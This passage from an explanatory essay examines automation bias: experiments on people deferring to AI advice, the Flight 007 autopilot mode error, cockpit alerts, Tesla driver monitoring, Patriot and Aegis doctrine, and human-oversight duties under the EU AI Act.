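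Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures than the other half, as one would expect if people avoid effort. They accepted more wrong figures, which the paper's abstract stresses, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

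Two other changes had no clear effect. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong judged the rest no differently from those whose first three were all right, which is surprising if early errors produce algorithm aversion. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% did not help either. That is some evidence against the idea that people in online experiments defer to AI because they have no incentive to check, although the bonus was only 75 pence.

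Participants who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures. Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance, but they measured those attitudes for only 1,230 of the participants. People who like AI may also differ from sceptics in other ways that affect accuracy.

The kind of error affected how often participants caught it far more than any of the experimental changes did. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules they had been given. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but recognizing this required knowing a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Anyone who deferred to the AI would have accepted it. Lack of knowledge explains both low rates better than automation bias does. Since everyone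 saw the AI's figures, we cannot tell from the experiment how many errors people would have made without them.

These results apply only indirectly to how engineers review code written by AI. An engineer can run a program, and a failed test is about as clear a warning as a gauge in the red. But a test can reveal errors only in the behaviour it covers. If the AI also wrote the tests, they may contain the same mistake about what the program should do, much as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot compared one dead-reckoning estimate with another.

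Approving the actions of an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, may be even harder. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that an agent's wrong judgement can carry over into later steps. A person asked to approve the tenth step may see nothing wrong with it if the mistake was in the second. None of these experiments had people review code or approve an agent's actions, so we can't assume their error rates apply to that work.

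### What happens as errors become rarer?

As a system improves, each check prevents less harm, so people can reasonably check less, unless they also start using the system for more serious decisions. The danger is that they reduce their checking faster than its errors decline.

Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and doctors catch 90 of them, leaving 10. A better version gives only 20 wrong answers, but the doctors now trust it and check nothing, so all 20 get through, twice as many as before. The new version reduces uncaught errors only if doctors catch more than half of its mistakes.

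The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. If a system makes 60 errors with digits and 40 with reporting rules, reviewers would catch about 62% of them at the rates Beck and colleagues found. If its developers then remove 90% of the digit errors but only half of the rule errors, 6 digit errors and 20 rule errors remain, and equally careful reviewers would catch about 43% of them. Reviewers would miss 15 errors instead of 38, but those 15 are more than half of the errors the system still makes.

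The experiments do not show how quickly people stop checking. The AI was wrong in half of the flawed group's cases in the trial of 44 physicians, about one in eight of CORA's answers, and about one in 44 cases in the lung trial. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the correct answer 35% of the time (17 of 48 cases). The corresponding figure for pathologists in the lung trial was at least 31%. But the tasks and the people were too different for this to show that deference stays constant as errors become rarer. All of these errors were also common compared with navigation system failures.

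A better system also makes a person's disagreement weaker evidence that the system is wrong. In cases where exactly one of them was right, CORA was right in 171 and the physicians in 48. In the lung trial, the ratio was at least 11 to 1 in the system's favor over the pathologists' unaided diagnoses. A pathologist who disagrees with such a system is therefore usually mistaken, and she may be right to defer even though she will sometimes abandon a correct diagnosis. Her opinion alone is a poor way to find the system's errors, and she would learn more from another laboratory test or from a colleague who has not seen the AI's answer.

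## Which displays and interfaces keep people checking?

No light in the cockpit of Flight 007 showed that the autopilot was in heading mode. According to Degani, the industry changed all autopilots after the accident to display the active mode, and certification now requires this display. "All" is probably too strong, since ICAO said in 1993 only that most newer aircraft showed heading mode. Degani is right that the display is now required, but the account is misleading because the United States had adopted the core of the requirement before the accident.

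### Mode displays before and after 1983

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Flight director systems* (1977) required flight directors, which show pilots how to steer by hand, to display their current mode. The FAA's *Automatic pilot system* (1978) required the same of autopilots that could follow navigation equipment. Neither rule counted the position of a selector switch as a display, but on Flight 007 the switch was the only indication of heading mode. Such standards normally apply only to new designs, and the FAA had certified the 747 in 1969, so airlines probably did not have to alter the 747s they already flew.

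The FAA widened the autopilot rule in 2006. The current text, eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, also requires the display to show armed modes and automatic mode changes, and to be visible to each pilot in all expected lighting. That would address Degani's worry that the crew of Flight 007 mistook amber for green in a dim cockpit. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which announced the change, lists accidents from the 1990s as reasons for it. In one, at Nagoya, Japan, the crew and the autopilot worked against each other and 264 people died. The FAA calculated that the rule would be worth its cost if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years, but was not certain that the changes would have prevented the earlier accidents.

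The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) recommends that designers show armed and engaged modes in different places and colours, and draw attention to the moment when an armed mode engages. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes such a display, in which an armed mode appears in white. When the mode becomes active, its name moves to another part of the display, turns green and stays highlighted for ten seconds.

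The highlight's weakness is that it marks only modes that engage. If one doesn't, nothing moves or lights up, and the pilot has to notice that something did not happen. The FAA separately recommends that a failure to engage be apparent, but it doesn't specify how.

Better mode displays have not stopped pilots from missing mode changes. The 747-400 pilots whose eye movements researchers recorded had a more modern display than the crew of Flight 007, but they often missed automatic changes. Mumaw (2000) mentions one possible reason in *What's it doing now?*, a Boeing presentation about that study. Pilots choose a mode on one panel and read the result on another, so a pilot may look at the button he pressed and think he has checked the mode. The FAA accepts that a mode display alone may not be enough, and recommends an alert where missing a change would be dangerous.

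In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw finds that the displays on the newest jets have changed little because manufacturers want pilots to move between versions of an aircraft on the same licence and want to avoid new training and certification risks. He proposes an additional screen, which airlines could fit to existing aircraft, to show in simple graphics what the autopilot is doing and will do next.

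The other well-known change after 1983 was satellite navigation. Degani reports that the disaster led President Reagan to offer the world's airlines free use of GPS, then a military system, which became fully operational only in 1995. A more accurate position would have done little for Flight 007, because the INS was already calculating where the aircraft was, and the *Royal Majesty* ran aground even though it had GPS.

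### Alerts for leaving the route

An alert can sound when the aircraft strays from its planned route by more than a set limit, so the pilot doesn't have to remember to check.

The designer of a deviation alert has to decide what counts as the intended path. The FAA recommends a clear indication when the autopilot departs from a pilot's direct command, such as a target altitude, or from a programmed one, such as crossing a waypoint. But an autopilot holding a selected heading has not departed from its direct command. To warn a crew who have forgotten that they are in heading mode, the alert must compare the aircraft's position with the stored route, whatever mode is engaged.

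Such an alert also produces false alarms. A crew who fly 30 NM off track to avoid a thunderstorm will set off an alert with a 20 NM limit, and if that happens often, they will learn to silence it. A wider limit reduces false alarms but delays the warning when the crew really are off course.

The alert also needs correct position data, which the *Royal Majesty*'s alarm lacked. It can therefore warn a crew who have a working navigation system but aren't using it, yet miss a fault in the system itself.

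A second alert on the ground helps with both the nuisance and the delay. Many airliners now send their positions to ocean controllers by satellite, and controllers can set the equipment to report automatically when an aircraft strays a given distance from its route. These controllers do not share the crew's belief about which autopilot mode is engaged.

### Showing how confident the system is

Some aids display how likely they are to be right in each case, so people know which answers to check. McGuirl and Sarter tested this with 30 instructor pilots in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids by presenting dynamic system confidence information* (2006). The pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The second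 group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more willing to reverse an initial response that was not working.

A confidence display helps less when the person has no knowledge to add to the system's. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making*, found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI system but did not by themselves improve decisions. For example, telling a doctor that a system is unsure about an X-ray helps little if she can't read the X-ray either.

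The confidence scores must also be accurate. If a system assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and only 70 are right, a user who doesn't check them will let through 30 errors when she expected 10.

### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes people think before they can accept automated advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose substitutes for ingredients high in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation.

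Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, which matters if they can switch a feature off or buy a rival product. The benefit was also smaller for people who enjoy effortful thinking less, and they may need the help most.

Deciding before seeing a system's advice can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Whether this helps depends on how often the AI is right compared with the radiologist. Deciding first also doesn't fully protect correct answers, since the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* abandoned some of the correct answers they had recorded earlier.

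In Beck and colleagues' study, having to type a correction made reviewers less willing to reject the AI's figures. A designer who wants people to check should therefore make accepting a figure take as much work as rejecting it, for example by asking the reviewer to mark the table cell that supports the figure.

### When do explanations help?

People often catch fewer errors when an AI system explains its answers. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

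In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied when explanations help. Across five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation was easy to check. A line drawn through the maze, for example, may help because seeing whether it crosses a wall is much quicker than finding the way out from scratch. Higher pay for correct answers also affected how much people over-relied, which suggests that some had been saving effort on purpose.

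Later work with language models fits this account. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources help only if readers can tell whether they support the answer, and some of the physicians Chanda and colleagues studied evidently could not.

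### Giving the task back for a while

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried another approach in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. People in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel while automation watched the engines. For the first 40 minutes, they were poor at noticing its failures. Some then had to watch the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than before. The manual period helped both when everyone was given it and when only the poor monitors were.

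Practice at the task may have reminded them what a failure looked like, or the change may have made them more alert. The sessions were too short to show how long the improvement would last on a ten-hour flight. At each handover, a pilot may also think the machine is doing the task when he is supposed to do it himself, which is the kind of mode error the measure is supposed to prevent.

### Driver monitoring and Tesla's Autopilot

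Partly automated cars have provided a test of some of these ideas among millions of people without pilots' training. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, missed motorway exits while using Autopilot in 2016 because he was "immersed in emails or calls". Within weeks, an American driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts telling him to keep his hands on the wheel.

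The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later examined nearly a thousand crashes. Kahn and colleagues report that it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and that it judged Autopilot's design insufficient to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on the steering function, and suspended the function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later NHTSA opened a new investigation, which covered the update. In November 2024 Kahn and colleagues still considered the update's effect unclear.

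The crashes show that some drivers stopped watching the road despite Autopilot's reminders. Crash counts can't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous, because the same people might have crashed as often without it.

A 2024 study published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tracked 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated because the driver had not responded fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how the warnings were timed and how to stop them from escalating, but had not necessarily learned to watch the road. About half of the warnings came while the driver already had a hand on the wheel, because the car sensed force on the wheel rather than attention.

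Cameras that track the driver's eyes are harder to fool, since they can detect when he is looking at his phone instead of the road. But Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, caution that looking at an indication does not ensure that a person is aware of it or understands it, and that people can be aware of things they have not looked at directly. A camera would therefore miss a driver who stares ahead while thinking about work, and might needlessly warn one who has already seen the hazard. A reminder works best when the only way to respond is to do the check, which is not the case with "Keep your hands on the wheel."

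### Should the automation be able to overrule the pilot?

The measures so far leave the final decision to the person, but Airbus and Boeing have disagreed about whether that is always wise. Kahn and colleagues describe Airbus's limits as hard and Boeing's as soft. If an Airbus pilot pulls back too far, the computers normally stop the nose from rising enough to cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. A Boeing pilot gets warnings but can keep pulling back.

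Critics of each approach can point to a famous accident. In June 2009, ice caused the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, to disagree over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and the aircraft lost its computerized protection against stalling. The pilots then stalled it amid a confusing series of alerts. French investigators found that the stall warning stopped when the measured speed was too low for the computers to treat as valid, and returned when the pilots lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. Some critics also argued that years of protection had weakened pilots' flying skills.

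In October 2018 and March 2019, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft after a sensor on each gave false readings. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Pilots could override MCAS, but Boeing had told them little about it, and they did not react as the company had assumed.

These accidents do not show that either approach is safer. In both accidents, the aircraft stopped behaving as its pilots had learned to expect. Kahn and her co-authors conclude that either philosophy can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it. Comparing their safety would require accident rates from similar aircraft on similar routes, and differences in training would still be hard to account for.

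### What would have helped Flight 007?

The answer partly depends on whether the crew forgot to select INS or selected it too late.

| Measure | If they forgot INS | If they selected INS too late |
|---|---|---|
| Light for heading mode | Might have helped | Would probably have helped more, since the switch pointed to INS |
| Separate displays for armed and engaged modes | No help, since INS was neither | Might have prevented them from mistaking amber for green |
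| Alarm when a mode stays armed for several minutes | No help | Very likely to have helped |
| Alarm for distance from the stored route | Very likely to have helped | Very likely to have helped |
| Confidence display | No help, since the INS was accurate | No help, for the same reason |
| Hard limits of the Airbus kind | No help, since the aircraft was flying safely | No help, for the same reason |

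A confidence display might even have done harm. It would have correctly shown high confidence in the INS position, and the crew could have taken that as further proof that they were on course. An explanation would have helped only if it made the error easy to see, as a map showing the route and the aircraft would have.

The crew had no advice to accept or reject, but they could still have committed to an answer first if the equipment had required them to enter the distance they expected at each waypoint before it showed the real one. At NABIE they would have expected nearly zero and seen about 60 NM. Giving back part of the task would have helped if the crew had to work out their own position from time to time. Steering by hand would not have been enough, because they would have held the same 245° heading.

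Attention reminders look like the weakest of the measures aimed at the crew. The waypoint light already prompted the crew at every reporting point, and they responded by making a radio call. Like Tesla drivers, they could respond to the prompt without doing the check.

The alarm for distance from the route is the most convincing, because it would have worked after either mistake and would not have relied on anyone choosing to look. If the aircraft drifted steadily between its known positions, an alarm set at 10 NM would have sounded at about 13:42, before Bethel. One set at 20 NM would have sounded at about 13:56, and one set at 50 NM at about 14:23, more than two hours before Soviet fighters first tried to intercept the aircraft. An alarm set at 50 NM would seldom have gone off by mistake. The crew might still have silenced it, but they would first have had to explain to themselves why it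 had sounded, and they could have displayed the cross-track error by moving a switch one position. The INS was already calculating that error, so the alarm would have needed no new sensor.

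## What do training, crew procedures and law add?

An airline can change its training and procedures in months, whereas fitting a new alarm to a fleet of aircraft takes years. Telling people to check the automation is even easier. But an instruction is only useful if people who receive it catch more errors than people who don't, and several experiments have tested whether they do.

### Does a second person help?

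In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students flew the simulation alone and 96 flew it in pairs, all with an aid that sometimes failed. In each pair, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot had to help watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

The pairs did not differ significantly from the students who worked alone, either in the events they missed or in the wrong instructions they followed. Earlier research gave reasons both for and against expecting pairs to do better. A second person should notice some of what the first one misses, and people often do familiar tasks better in company, but they also loaf in groups and distract each other.

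Students missed 31% of the unannounced events overall. If two people each miss 31% and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). A drop from 31% to 10% would have been obvious with 48 crews of each kind, so the co-pilots cannot have worked as independent monitors. Their arithmetic task may have kept them too busy, or both students may have taken the aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The crew of Flight 007 may have had a similar problem, since each of the three could have assumed that another was watching the navigation.

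A real co-pilot may be more useful than these students were, because airline crews learn to divide the work and call out readings to each other. Skitka mentions a parallel simulation at NASA in which professional pilots flew in pairs and still showed automation bias. The simulation had no solo pilots for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the second pilot helped.

### Telling people to check

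Half of Skitka's crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference. The word appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, so it didn't show which ones needed checking, and a student could read it and press the button without checking.

Besides the usual warning that the aid could fail, the crews received one of three kinds of training.

| What the training added | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
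|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 (64%) |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 (55%) |
| They must check, and people tend to make errors of omission and commission | 2.59 (43%) |

The third group did significantly better than either of the others. The second group had received the same order to check, so the improvement seems to have come from the explanation of the errors. The third group still followed more than two in five wrong instructions.

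None of the training reduced omission errors, probably because an instruction from the aid can remind people of their training, but nothing reminds them when the aid fails to announce an event. To catch those events, the students had to keep checking the gauges throughout the flight.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. They can't eliminate it, but Skitka's result suggests that the right training can reduce one half of the problem. She tested the students right after training, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

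### Letting trainees see the system fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared warning people that an automated system can fail with also letting them see it fail. Their participants were 24 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, the aid gave half of them no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenters made sure they knew. For the other half, it worked perfectly.

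The students then used the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed it too.

The first group apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second group had learned from training. With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap at the first missed alarm is too large to be easily explained by chance. It is much better for people to experience their first missed alarm in a simulator, where it can't cause an accident.

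The training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. On the last fault, the aid named the wrong cause, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who had seen the aid miss faults had learned not to assume that all was well when it gave no alarm, but they still trusted its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system any more closely between alarms.

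Most of the students who ordered the wrong repair had not checked every reading they needed, but about one in five had checked them all and still followed the aid. More checking would not have prevented those students' mistakes.

Because these lessons are so narrow, trainees may have to experience each important kind of failure. If pilots learn in the same way, a crew who had practised dealing with a faulty INS would not have learned to check whether a working INS was steering the aircraft.

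### Making people answer for their decisions

Mosier and colleagues tried making professional pilots accountable for how they used the automation, and found no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable made fewer errors and were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among students.

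Imposed accountability has worked better with students. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated battle with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but the difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters had made accountable. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, also found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

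The pilots may have responded less because they were already accountable. A student in an experiment normally answers to nobody, so having to justify her decisions changes her situation. An airline pilot can already lose his licence or his life through a mistake, so being questioned by one more person adds little. If so, airlines would gain little by threatening pilots with more blame. A feeling of responsibility might still help, but the experiment doesn't show how to produce it.

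### Plotting a position at every waypoint

Procedure on ocean routes calls for crews to compare the INS position with their clearance at each waypoint and, soon afterwards, to plot the aircraft's new position on a chart. These checks do not depend on anyone feeling suspicious or responsible.

The procedure requires the crew to check their position at a set time, even if they have no doubts. A pilot who only asks himself whether he is on course can answer from what he already believes. But to mark his latitude and longitude on a chart, he must read them from a display, and he can then see whether the mark falls on the planned route.

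Plotting the aircraft's position after a waypoint is useful because some errors begin at the waypoint. Suppose an aircraft flying at 8 NM a minute passes over a waypoint but fails to make an 8° turn. A minute later it is only about 1 NM off its route, which a crew could take for ordinary INS drift. After ten minutes it is about 11 NM off.

A crew can use the plot to detect that the autopilot is in the wrong mode, because the INS calculates the position regardless of what is steering the aircraft. Crews also had to check the INS against the radio beacon at Bethel, because the plot cannot show an error in the INS itself, just as the charts on the *Royal Majesty* could not show the GPS fault.

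The crew of Flight 007 had written guidance, including a bulletin in Korean on North Pacific procedures that the airline issued in June 1983, eleven weeks before the flight. They evidently skipped the checks or did them carelessly. In Skitka's study, too, students who were ordered to check did not do significantly better than those who were only permitted to.

A written procedure ensures that a crew checks something only if somebody would notice a missed check. Nobody outside the cockpit could see whether the crew had plotted anything. The controllers heard the position reports, but the crew could make those from the alert light alone. If the controllers had also required the latitude and longitude on the INS display at that moment, the crew would have had to read the numbers, and at NABIE the controller would have received a position about 60 NM too far north. Having one pilot read the coordinates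 aloud while the other compares them with the flight plan works similarly, though it fails if both pilots skip it.

### Patriot and Aegis

The way an organisation expects people to use a system also affects how much they defer to it. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are similar air-defence systems. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, help to identify them, and have a mode in which they fire unless a person intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services trained people to use these systems.

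Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because operators have very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics later said the Army's training had relied on rote drills and given operators too little practice in judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave operators another reason to trust it.

According to Breaking Defense, much of Patriot's software came from an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere. Almost everything that system detected would have been hostile, and letting one missile through could have killed millions. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, but its software was still biased towards firing. Neither the operators nor the Army's leaders understood this.

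In the 2003 Iraq War, two of eleven Patriot launches shot down allied aircraft. Breaking Defense reports that the batteries were in automatic mode when one of them hit a British Tornado. The Army then tried to put people back in control by holding the launchers on standby, but left automatic engagement on so that Patriot could keep tracking threats. When a sensor gave a false reading of an incoming missile, an officer gave the order "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the crews should prepare to fire. The order reconnected the launchers to the computer, which was still in automatic mode, and Patriot fired a missile that killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18.

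On this account, the second shootdown began with a mode error. The officer in Iraq thought the weapons would not fire without another order, but his own order had met the last condition for firing. The crew of Flight 007 may have made a similar error, thinking a mode was engaged when it was only armed.

Kahn and colleagues say instead that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. That would be a commission error, and a change of mode would not have prevented it. In automatic mode, the operator's only task was to recognise the mistake and stop the system in time. Major General Michael Vane described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic".

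John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system, argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also argues that automation doesn't reduce the need for expertise, because people often need deep knowledge of the system to know when to intervene.

The Navy left more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a radar contact, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might not be working properly. That warning did not necessarily make sailors slower to fire, because the manual also told them to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it had not sent the correct reply and time was short. Three years earlier, the crew of the *Vincennes* had shot down an airliner that Aegis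 had identified correctly.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can encourage either deference or doubt, and the two services' doctrine and training support this. The comparison does not show which approach is safer, because Patriot and Aegis crews faced different threats, and two shootdowns on one side and one on the other are too few to compare, especially since nobody has counted how often each approach prevented a mistake.

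### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that help select job applicants or assess people's credit, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover military systems like Patriot, and it leaves airliners mainly to aviation law.

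Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically. The provider must build in suitable measures where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

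Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as a hospital or a bank. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues treat as a case of automation bias, suggests why the law mentions authority. Faulty accounting software showed money missing from local branches, and 736 of the people who ran them were wrongly prosecuted. Many disputed the figures but had no power to overrule the system, and the managers who had that power believed it.

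Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Skitka's pairs are a reason to keep the two checks separate, since a second reviewer who simply agrees with the first catches no additional errors.

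None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Can people do what the law asks?

Critics object that such rules assume people can catch a system's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a person is officially in charge. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst quoted by Breaking Defense, similarly argues that inattentive operators provide only "the illusion of human judgment".

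Skitka's third training group comes close to a test of Article 14's clause on awareness. Those students had just learned about automation bias, yet they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. A warning in a user manual would probably be less effective than that training.

One reply is that the Act requires accuracy and risk management as well as awareness, so the overseer is not meant to be the only safeguard. Partial success can also be worthwhile. With Skitka's best training, students followed about a third fewer wrong instructions, and without an overseer nobody would catch any. Kahn and colleagues accept that a person in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but think that a well-judged combination of human and technical safeguards offers the best chance of reducing the risk.

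This reply is convincing only if somebody measures what the overseers catch, and Article 14 sets no minimum for this. Green proposes requiring government agencies to produce evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. One way to get such evidence is to plant known errors in the work. If a hospital inserts 50 wrong results among 1,000 and its doctors catch 20, it learns that they catch about 40% of errors of that kind.

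Airport security already does something like this. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which gives screeners practice at spotting something they rarely see and shows their employers how often they miss it. In other settings, the planted errors would have to cover every important way the system can fail, because Bahner's students became warier only of the kind of failure they had seen.
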